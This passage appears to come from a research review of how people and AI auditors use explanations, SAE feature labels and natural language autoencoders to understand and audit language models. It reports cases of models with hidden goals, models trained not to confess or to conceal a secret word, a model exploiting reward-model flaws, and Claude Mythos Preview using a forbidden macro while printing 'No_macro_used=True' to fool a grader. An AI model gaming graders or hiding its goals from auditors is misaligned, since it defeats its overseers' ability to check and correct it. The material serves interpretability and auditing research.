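Each percentage in the table comes from 100 predictions, so even the largest gain amounts to six more correct answers. The overall gain is about 14 correct answers in 700. If all the predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7, but each student made many predictions, so this range is only a rough guide. Reliably detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 9,000 independent predictions in each phase. The experiment therefore can't show whether the explanations helped a little,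 did nothing or did slight harm, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that it had little power to detect small effects.

The rise in confidence is too large to dismiss in the same way, but some of it may have come from practice, since the phase with explanations came second. The instructions also described the explanation as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", although GPT-4 had written it about the first question. This may have made the explanation seem more relevant than it was.

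Students' notes suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned a US programme that gives eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a reader could apply that rule directly to a follow-up question about who is guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a student inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

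Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improved predictions by both people and AI judges. Scores rose by about 31 points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one, but much of the weaker judge's gain came from attempting more questions. Judges could decline to guess, and declining counted as a wrong answer. When the weaker judge read GPT-4's explanations, its accuracy on the questions it attempted changed by between −3 and +7 points, depending on the type of question and explanation. The AI judge's predictions matched the students' only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for human readers.

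### Data scientists and planted defects

Earlier studies of technically trained readers mostly used plots and heat maps. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), led by Harmanpreet Kaur, studied how data scientists used two common interpretability tools. One was a generalized additive model, which predicts by adding up values from a separate curve for each fact about a case. The other was SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each fact. The researchers interviewed six people about common problems in their work, watched 11 data scientists look for such problems with the tools, and surveyed another 197. Data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

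Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted defects and asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that recognize dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions, and heat maps showing which parts of each image had influenced the prediction, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

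One model relied on the background instead of the dog. Depending on the kind of heat map, its median rating was 2 or 3, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Most testers said the heat maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Testers rejected other defective models more firmly, including one trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see the predictions were wrong.

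This suggests that people learned something from the heat maps of the background-reliant model, though there was no group without heat maps for comparison. It also suggests a problem for auditors, because a model with a hidden goal may give good answers throughout an audit, leaving them without the clue that testers relied on most.

Two years later, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger study with 200 people, including 30 machine-learning researchers and 21 practitioners. The defective model again relied on an irrelevant feature of the images. Adebayo's team warned only one of the two groups about such features. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

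| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the defective model. All three kinds of explanation lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much, so they seem to have made people warier without helping them tell the two models apart. Heat maps and concept scores did produce a gap between the two models' ratings, but medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure.

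Among people who were warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected the defective model. A concept score measures how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept the user chooses to test, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Someone who doesn't suspect the tag won't test for it, and Adebayo and colleagues found that scores for other concepts didn't reveal the problem.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some kinds of explanation may reveal a flaw nobody suspected. Its method evaluates the explanations themselves, so it tests whether they contain the necessary information, not whether a human reader would find it.

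In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) report a preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. On this account, the tools made practitioners feel finished too soon. Requiring everyone to spend the same time would be a good test. If practitioners with the tools still did worse, stopping early couldn't be the whole reason.

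### Adding plain words to a plot

A language model could describe plots for people who misread them. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with 128 online workers and seven kinds of plot, including heat maps, a SHAP chart of one patient's risk of death, and curves predicting demand for rental bikes. Everyone saw each plot both alone and with an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had received an image of the plot and some background about the model being explained. People felt that they understood more with the explanations. Agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

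Nobody tested whether participants understood the models or could spot a bad prediction. Participants whose sense of understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust, and this link statistically accounted for nearly all of the average rise in trust. Truss and colleagues point out that this pattern is consistent with an illusion of understanding as well as with real understanding.

The text may also have raised trust for reasons unrelated to the plot. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. Its explanation of a heat map of a circuit board mentioned that such heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help anyone read the heat map. Participants' sense of understanding rose more for this heat map than for any other plot.

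Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance, even though the circuit-board explanation alone was roughly 200 words long. Some participants may have skimmed the explanations and still felt better informed.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how people used an AI's advice. In the study, 306 people decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. Three other groups could also explore five kinds of explanation, each through a different interface: a dashboard, a chatbot with fixed options, or a similar chatbot that steered people towards the facts behind their own first decision. A fifth group could ask a GPT-4 chatbot questions in their own words, and it chose suitable explanations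 and described them in fluent prose.

| Help with the AI's advice | Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Kept own answer when only the person was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chatbot with fixed options | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chatbot steered by first decision | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% |

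Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people who got any of the explanations gave up far more of their own correct answers than people who got none. Those who talked to GPT-4 gave up the most, significantly more than those with the dashboard. They took an average of 62 minutes, compared with 22 for people who got no explanations. Kaur's practitioners may have stopped too early, but these people put in plenty of effort and still deferred to the AI. The GPT-4 group was added later to the preregistered design, so its results are less certain than the others.

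The GPT-4 group also scored worst on what He and colleagues call objective understanding. They asked people which three facts had most influenced their own decision, and compared the answers with the facts that had most influenced the AI. This is an odd measure of understanding, because someone who understood the AI perfectly but thought it used the wrong facts would score low.

In an exploratory analysis, people who felt they understood the AI better tended to overrely on it more. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, made worse by fluent conversation. But people inclined to trust automation also reported understanding the AI better, so a trusting disposition could explain both. The preregistered chatbots also didn't make people feel they understood the AI significantly better than the dashboard did. These explanations increased overreliance, but the experiment doesn't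 establish that a false sense of understanding was the cause.

### Does expertise protect?

There is some evidence that expertise helps. Weisberg's neuroscientists weren't fooled by irrelevant remarks about the brain, and people who were good at identifying birds were also good at deciding when to follow an AI. In Truss's experiment, frequent users of explanation tools gained less understanding and trust from the added text. They may have been harder to impress, but they also reported more understanding to begin with, so perhaps they had less to learn from the text. But trust rose more among people with more education and among those who used AI more often.

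The evidence against relying on expertise is stronger, because it includes people doing tasks close to their own work. Kaur's practitioners were worse at answering questions about a model with tools made for that purpose than without them. MIT Solve's experts were swayed by GPT-4's rationales as much as other evaluators were, and clinicians didn't clearly recover from a biased model's advice when they could see its explanations. These results show that expertise isn't enough, but it may still make a difference, because Kaur's experiment had no novices to compare with the practitioners, and Adebayo's published medians combine researchers with people who had never worked with machine learning.

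Of these readers, Kaur's practitioners probably resemble auditors most. They work with models professionally, and the experiment scored their understanding of the model rather than their acceptance of its answer. But they weren't reading prose about activations. Hong and Roth's students had a task closer to an auditor's, since they had to predict a language model's behavior from its own description of itself, but only two of the 28 reported knowing explanation methods in depth. The people who questioned a GPT-4 chatbot about a loan model were in much the same position as an auditor questioning an activation oracle, though most had no background in machine learning.

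Auditors also differ from Adebayo's participants, who either had no warning or knew what kind of flaw to look for. An auditor usually knows that something may be wrong but not what it is, so we can't tell from either group how well an auditor would do.

Unlike nearly all of them, she can usually run the model again. Before relying on an explanation, she can write down what it implies the model will do on a new input, and then try that input. If the prediction is wrong, she would learn before writing her verdict that she understands the model less well than she thought, much as Chromik's online workers learned from their test scores.

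## How often are machine-written accounts of a model's internals wrong?

Many machine-written accounts of a model's internals are wrong, so it matters that readers miss errors. The best measurements concern natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into prose. Most of the specific claims NLAs make about the text a model was reading are false. Researchers have documented some striking mistakes in feature labels but have no reliable overall error rate. Nobody knows how often either kind of account is wrong about a model's plans or beliefs, which auditors care about most, because there is usually nothing to check such claims against.

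### How models label features

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, so models usually write the labels. To score a label, researchers show it to another model, which predicts where the feature will be active in new passages. The label scores higher when those predictions are more accurate.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) traces this method to OpenAI, which used GPT-4 in 2023 to simulate a feature's activity from its label. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI described a cheaper test, in which the scoring model only has to pick out the passages that activate the feature. The group estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

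A label can score well and still be wrong. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. The usual test rarely shows that the first label is too broad, because it compares the feature's passages with random ones, and few random passages contain "stop". If one random passage in 500 did, a test with 20 random passages would have a 4% chance of including any that reveal the problem.

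An auditor usually reads a feature's label because the feature is active. If the label is too narrow, she may conclude that the model is processing something that isn't there. A label that is too broad misleads her when the feature is inactive. For example, if a feature labelled "deception" responds only to deception in spy novels, its inactivity is no evidence that the model is being honest.

EleutherAI found that labels tend to be too narrow when the labelling model sees only the strongest activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues had described a related problem in 2021. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT could suggest that it responded to one simple idea in one collection of text and a different idea in another.

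Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found similar mistakes in public labels for features of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", apparently because both words begin with "coff". Another, labelled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was active on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a picture. When the researchers turned the coffee feature down, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin", so the feature did influence the model's choice of words, but not in the way its label suggested.

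Ronge and colleagues also found good labels, including one for a different coffee feature that worked in German and Japanese. Because they picked their examples by hand, the examples don't show how common bad labels are.

A label can also correctly describe the texts that activate a feature without describing the feature's effect on the model's output. One feature was active on punctuation and words such as prepositions, and EleutherAI's labelling model found no pattern in the texts. The feature made words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next, but the labelling model identified this effect only after it received a list of the words the feature promoted.

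Researchers test a feature's label against both what activates the feature and how the feature affects the model's output. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a test for each. The input test checks whether texts that fit the label activate the feature more than neutral texts do. In the output test, researchers turn the feature up and see whether a judge can use the label to pick out the resulting text. The input test follows Huang and colleagues, who examined labels for single neurons in 2023. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reports that causal tests of these neuron labels found many errors and little evidence that the neurons had the effects the labels implied.

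Scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). On the test in which a model picks out passages, this share was 0.82 in a small model and 0.93 in a larger one when they only reworded the labels, but 0.18 and 0.07 when they changed the random draw of example passages. The ten top-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict.

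Low values could partly mean that the features were about equally easy to label, which would leave few lasting differences to find. Either way, a slightly higher score in a single test isn't a good reason for an auditor to trust one label more than another.

### How an NLA learns to write

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from those paragraphs alone.

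A verbalizer that has never been given an activation in place of a word writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first gave both copies a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. Claude had the text but not the activation, so its answers were guesses, mostly summaries of the text. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

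In the next stage, the two models train together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. If *h* is the activation, scaled to length 1, and *z* is the verbalizer's text, the quantity to minimize is

loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The verbalizer becomes more likely to write texts that lead to small errors, and the reconstructor gets better at reading them. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

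FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that always predicted the average would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

This loss doesn't reward truth or readability. It is no higher for a false sentence, or for gibberish, if the reconstruction is just as close. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. NLA readings are readable mainly because Claude's summaries were, and because a separate penalty limits how far the verbalizer moves from its starting behaviour, so their fluency isn't evidence that the training worked.

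### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

Many claims in the readings are unsupported even after training, although true claims can still help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims in readings of Claude Opus 4.6 against the text Opus was processing. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people, places and other entities, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. If these errors were independent, a reading with one claim of each kind would be entirely right about 4% of the time.

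The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, when Opus was processing a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that wasn't in the passage. Such errors are harder to spot than random ones because they fit what a knowledgeable reader would expect. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

NLAs for smaller, open models seem to do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. One AI judge compared each reading's claims with the source text. Another was given only the reading and either answered questions about the text's topic, grammar and other properties, or picked the text's true continuation from ten options.

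| Model under study | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

Readings with this many false claims can still be useful because a reading can identify a text by its theme while getting nearly every detail wrong. One source sentence gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The reading correctly indicated that the sentence was about someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". With that information, a reader could easily pick the right continuation from ten options, but couldn't say who the sentence was about.

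The table probably overstates how often readings are wrong about activations. Lek and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the source text didn't state or imply it, but an activation can contain things that aren't in the text. For example, when Claude planned to rhyme on "rabbit", an NLA's correct report of that plan could have been counted as unsupported. This clearly doesn't explain the three invented names, and most errors may well be like them. Still, neither Lek's figures nor Anthropic's measure how often NLAs are wrong about what a model is planning or thinking.

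Neither team found that claims became more accurate as reconstruction improved during training, but they disagree about whether the claims got worse. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased, whereas Anthropic found a flat rate of false claims. The teams used different models and judges, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

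Changing the reward can reduce unsupported claims. The usual loss gives no reward for a text that narrows the possibilities to two opposite activations, because their average is no closer to either one. Lek's team also gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, so that it could use the text to decide between the remaining possibilities. With this method, the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted fell from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, still a majority for both models, and the readings remained about as useful.

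Readings also leave things out. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Even then, the suspicion didn't appear in NLA readings taken from tokens right next to these remarks. An auditor therefore can't treat a thought's absence from a reading as good evidence that the model didn't have it.

Activation oracles have similar problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one why a model had given a particular answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They found such errors harder to recognize than an NLA's, because an oracle can build a plausible answer around the question it is asked. Rewording the questions shifted the oracles' scores by as much as 10%.

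### Starting from false summaries

An NLA's readings might be accurate more because of Claude's summaries than because of the activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a July 2026 experiment that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one NLA normally and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements related to the text. Another Claude model then judged how many of the NLAs' claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

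| Claude's summaries | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Final plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries ended up with nearly the same FVE as the normal NLA, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training on reconstruction made its claims very slightly more plausible and the normal NLA's claims much less plausible.

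One possible reason is that the reconstructor gets most of its useful information from a few true words. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when asked to write falsehoods, and the last word reveals a lot about the activation. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The reconstructor may also have learned to decode the false claims, if the verbalizer made similar false claims about similar activations.

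Training did remove false statements that didn't help reconstruction. In another run, every summary ended with the sentence "Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reconstruction training, probably because the readings had a length limit and a sentence repeated in every reading conveyed nothing about any particular activation. An auditor is therefore much more likely to see a wrong detail on the right topic than the same irrelevant sentence in every reading.

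The experiment doesn't show how larger models would behave. It used only a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's NLA for Qwen, and even the normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus. Yet the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, so comparing NLAs by FVE can be misleading about which is more accurate. With a larger model, training might correct more of the false claims, or the reconstructor might become better at decoding them.

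### Why good reconstruction doesn't make the words true

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand an NLA correctly. A simple case shows why. Take an NLA that works well and swap the words "dog" and "cat" in everything the verbalizer writes. Then have the reconstructor swap them back before it reads the text. If S stands for the swap, the result is

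reconstruction(S(S(z))) = reconstruction(z)

The two swaps cancel out, so the score doesn't change, but a human reader now misreads every mention of a dog or cat. An auditor therefore can't use the score to check whether she understands the verbalizer, because it measures whether the two models use words the same way.

The proof shows that such a code is possible, but not that real NLAs use one. The warm start makes a wholesale swap unlikely, because both models begin with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the readings, or translating them into French, reduced the FVE only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but these tests wouldn't detect a code made of false meanings, because paraphrasing and translation preserve those meanings.

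Denamganaï looked for private codes by using a reconstructor that hadn't been trained with the verbalizer, and found no sign of one in the NLA for Qwen but some sign in the NLA for Gemma. The main finding was that both NLAs were poor at helping a reader reject false descriptions, and private codes didn't explain this.

In that experiment, AI judges ranked a true description of a conversation against fluent false versions, each with one or two claims changed. On Denamganaï's scale, 0% is the score of a judge given evidence shuffled between conversations, and 100% is a perfect ranking. A judge that read the conversation itself scored 92% to 100%. The same judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it had only the NLA's reading. The readings were much more useful for matching descriptions to conversations, which fits the evidence that NLAs get themes right and details wrong.

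A second experiment came closer to auditors' questions by testing whether NLA readings show why a model gave its answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and Denamganaï reran the questions without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could detect the hint's influence, so the activations contained this information. But the NLA readings never mentioned the hint, and AI judges recovered little of the information from them. The results of both experiments come from two small models, and the first experiment used about 190 conversations. No human auditors took part.

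### Whose knowledge is in the account?

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can fill gaps with information from its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) examines two older ways of turning activations into text. LIT trains a verbalizer to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without special training.

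On questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT averaged 64% accuracy when given activations from Llama 3.1. The same kind of model also scored 64% when it read the original text without any activations. LIT's score therefore doesn't show that it learned anything from the activations that it couldn't have worked out from the text.

Li's team then invented people and trained a model on their countries, favourite foods and other details. The verbalizer hadn't been trained on these details, so in principle it could get them only from the model's activations. When the details fitted stereotypes about people's names, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details between people, accuracy fell to 3%. When even the countries and foods were imaginary, neither method got anything right.

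The verbalizers may not be the only cause of these failures. In a later version of the test, a probe trained directly on the activations did no better overall than the verbalizers, so the activations may have contained little of this information in a readable form. But Li and colleagues also reversed the test, teaching the details to the verbalizer and not to the model under study. LIT then gave answers matching those details 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. The details can't have come from the model under study, which had never learned them.

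An NLA's verbalizer begins as a copy of the model under study, so the two usually encode the same information. The verbalizer's guesses are therefore more likely to match what the model has learned, but they are also harder to distinguish from readings of the model's internal state. If an NLA mentions a Korean chronicle, the model may have represented it internally, or the verbalizer may have added it because similar texts often mention it.

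Verbalizers can also reveal information that a model has been trained to conceal. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The word appeared in NLA readings at 14% to 27% of token positions, even though the NLAs had been trained on the original models, without the secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used NLAs to describe how such models' activations differed from those of the originals, and recovered the secret word for most of the models.

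These results show that the same tool can produce both false details and useful discoveries. They don't completely rule out guessing, since a clever reader might work out "moon" from the model's hints. But an auditor looking for leads may not mind where a correct guess came from, as long as she checks it.

### Testing each claim, and a possible remedy

Dingeto tested whether an NLA's individual claims matter to its reconstruction score. The method is to change one claim in a reading to a false alternative, leave the rest alone, and see how much the score drops:

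drop = score(original reading) − score(reading with one claim changed)

If the drop exceeds a threshold, Dingeto calls the claim grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it. In readings of Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded, although the readings as a whole reconstructed the activations well. Paraphrasing the readings did little harm to reconstruction, but hiding their content words made it much worse, so the score seems to depend on the gist of a reading and very little on its particular facts.

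The 2% is a lower bound because reconstruction isn't very sensitive. In a related check, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed grounded claims at a similar rate, the true share would be 7% or 8%, though this correction is rough. The other claims aren't necessarily false, since an ungrounded claim may be true by chance. A grounded claim may also be false if the reconstructor has learned to rely on it.

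That last possibility did occur in small artificial tests. Dingeto built the stories from templates and so knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five normal training runs, the NLA developed private codes, in which a false word helped the reconstructor recover the activation. One code used a detail that the model hadn't read yet, so the activation couldn't have contained it. When Dingeto switched to an independently trained reconstructor, the codes mostly stopped working, but true claims still helped.

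Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims taught it to restructure its sentences in ways that improved its reward, but a separate check found no more grounded claims than before. Dingeto therefore proposes training the model under study instead, using a method called RECAP. It adds simple classifiers to the model during training that must predict chosen facts from its activations, which pushes the model to keep those facts in a form that is easy to read. An auditor can later train a new probe to look for the same facts and compare its results with the verbalizer's claims.

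In the artificial stories, NLAs for models trained this way stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. About 44% of the words the NLA claimed were in the text were actually there, compared with 6% without RECAP. The probe was more reliable than the NLA's written explanations. Given one true and one false claim, it rated the true one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

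A model that writes labels or readings might also mislead auditors on purpose, and a good prediction or reconstruction score wouldn't rule that out. Dingeto simulated a simple attack by replacing a true word in a reading with whichever false word lowered the reconstruction score least. The score fell about 87% less than it usually does for a false word. The probe still ranked true words above these false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but did no better than chance without it.

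RECAP's main limitation for auditors is that somebody has to choose the facts in advance. On words that Dingeto hadn't chosen, the probe had no advantage, so RECAP wouldn't help with a hidden goal that nobody thought to include. Developers also have to use the method while they train a model and can't add it afterwards. Even a correct probe shows only that a fact is present in the activation. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed, so an auditor could read a correct account of those facts and still be wrong about why the model acted as it did.

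## Do accounts of internals help auditors reach the right verdict?

An account that is mostly wrong can still help an auditor if it points her to something she can check, and she can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate one. Researchers therefore test verdicts directly by giving auditors a model with a known fault and seeing whether they find it. Few of these tests involve human auditors, because experts are scarce and can't repeat a test without already knowing the answer. AI agents can repeat a test hundreds of times, but they may not use auditing tools as people would.

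### Four human teams

In Anthropic's game with the model that favoured chocolate, three of the four human teams traced the model's odd behaviour to flaws in reward models and identified the 52 supposed flaws. These three teams had a sample of the model's training data, which included a few documents describing the flaws. Once they found those documents, they could read the list in them or ask the model for all its information on the subject. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed to find the cause of the behaviour.

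The most successful team found the documents in 90 minutes with only one researcher. It gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active sparse autoencoder (SAE) features until it found one for flaws in reward models. Anthropic later typed the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and found the documents just as easily. Both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems misbehaving, so the feature may have been active simply because of this similarity, in which case it didn't reveal a secret the model was keeping.

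Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did better than search at explaining a particular response. When the model wrote an omelette recipe with chocolate in it, the researchers searched the training data and found only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model flaws. The researchers already knew the answer when they made this comparison, and an auditor who didn't would have had to pick those features out from others about cooking.

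Four teams are too few to show which tools work. If one team had failed at random, there was a one-in-four chance it would be the team without data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and says its work doesn't establish whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

### Agents playing the same game

In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools won this game 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used the game to develop the agent. Agents also lose track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring which tools would help human auditors.

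The 2025 agents could win with an SAE only if its training text included the documents about reward models, which raised the suspicion that SAEs might mostly be a way of searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text only. They gave these tools to a new agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the game. To win, the agent had to show that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

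In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditing agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Without one, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA across the response, and found readings that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. A single team of human auditors had failed without the training data.

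This is the best evidence that accounts of internals can lead to a correct verdict, but agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer represented reward-model flaws, an advantage that real auditors lack. This mattered because NLAs trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals. The change was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

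NLAs also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data. They didn't help agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the documents about reward models. Those agents found the documents almost immediately and did better than agents with all the data, which mostly searched the later stages. NLAs didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours. They mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause.

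### Release audits

Anthropic has also used NLAs on models it was about to release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA readings mentioned Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations, the readings mentioned the language the model would switch to long before it did so, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response. They then found such examples in the training data, which is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the NLA being right.

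In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA readings, the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this. The readings also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and wasn't planning to deceive anyone. A more suspicious auditor could have read the same words as evidence of intent.

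The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview is weaker. The model had to write a program without macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". NLA readings described this as a trick to mislead a grader. To study such reasoning, the researchers asked a different model, Opus 4.6, for an odd number while its instructions offered a reward for even ones. It usually gave an even number. When they edited "reward" to "penalty" in the readings and shifted the activations to match, it gave odd numbers more often. This shows that a reading can capture something about rewards that affects a model's answer, but it doesn't show what Mythos Preview intended. The result also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the model's preference for even numbers through Anthropic's public service.

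The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 mentions activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features, but not NLAs. In May 2026, Anthropic said it looked forward to using NLAs in further investigations. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic still used interpretability tools to look for unspoken suspicions of being tested, mostly with warnings about how far to trust them. The paper doesn't specify whether those tools included NLAs.

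Karvonen and colleagues also doubt that auditors needed an NLA to come up with the explanations in the Opus 4.6 cases. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models without giving the causes, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses at the cause. For every behaviour, both models had the NLA's explanation among their first three guesses at least six times out of ten, and usually every time. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have hinted at them. An auditor with three plausible guesses still has to work out which is right, and the NLA may have helped with that.

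### Good evidence, wrong verdict

AuditBench tests whether tools help an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, identify hidden behaviours in other models. Sheshadri and colleagues built its 56 models by training four versions of Llama 3.3 for each of 14 behaviours. Two versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it and two from example conversations. The researchers then trained all four not to confess, using a milder method on one version in each pair and a stronger method on the other. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one of twelve other tools. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

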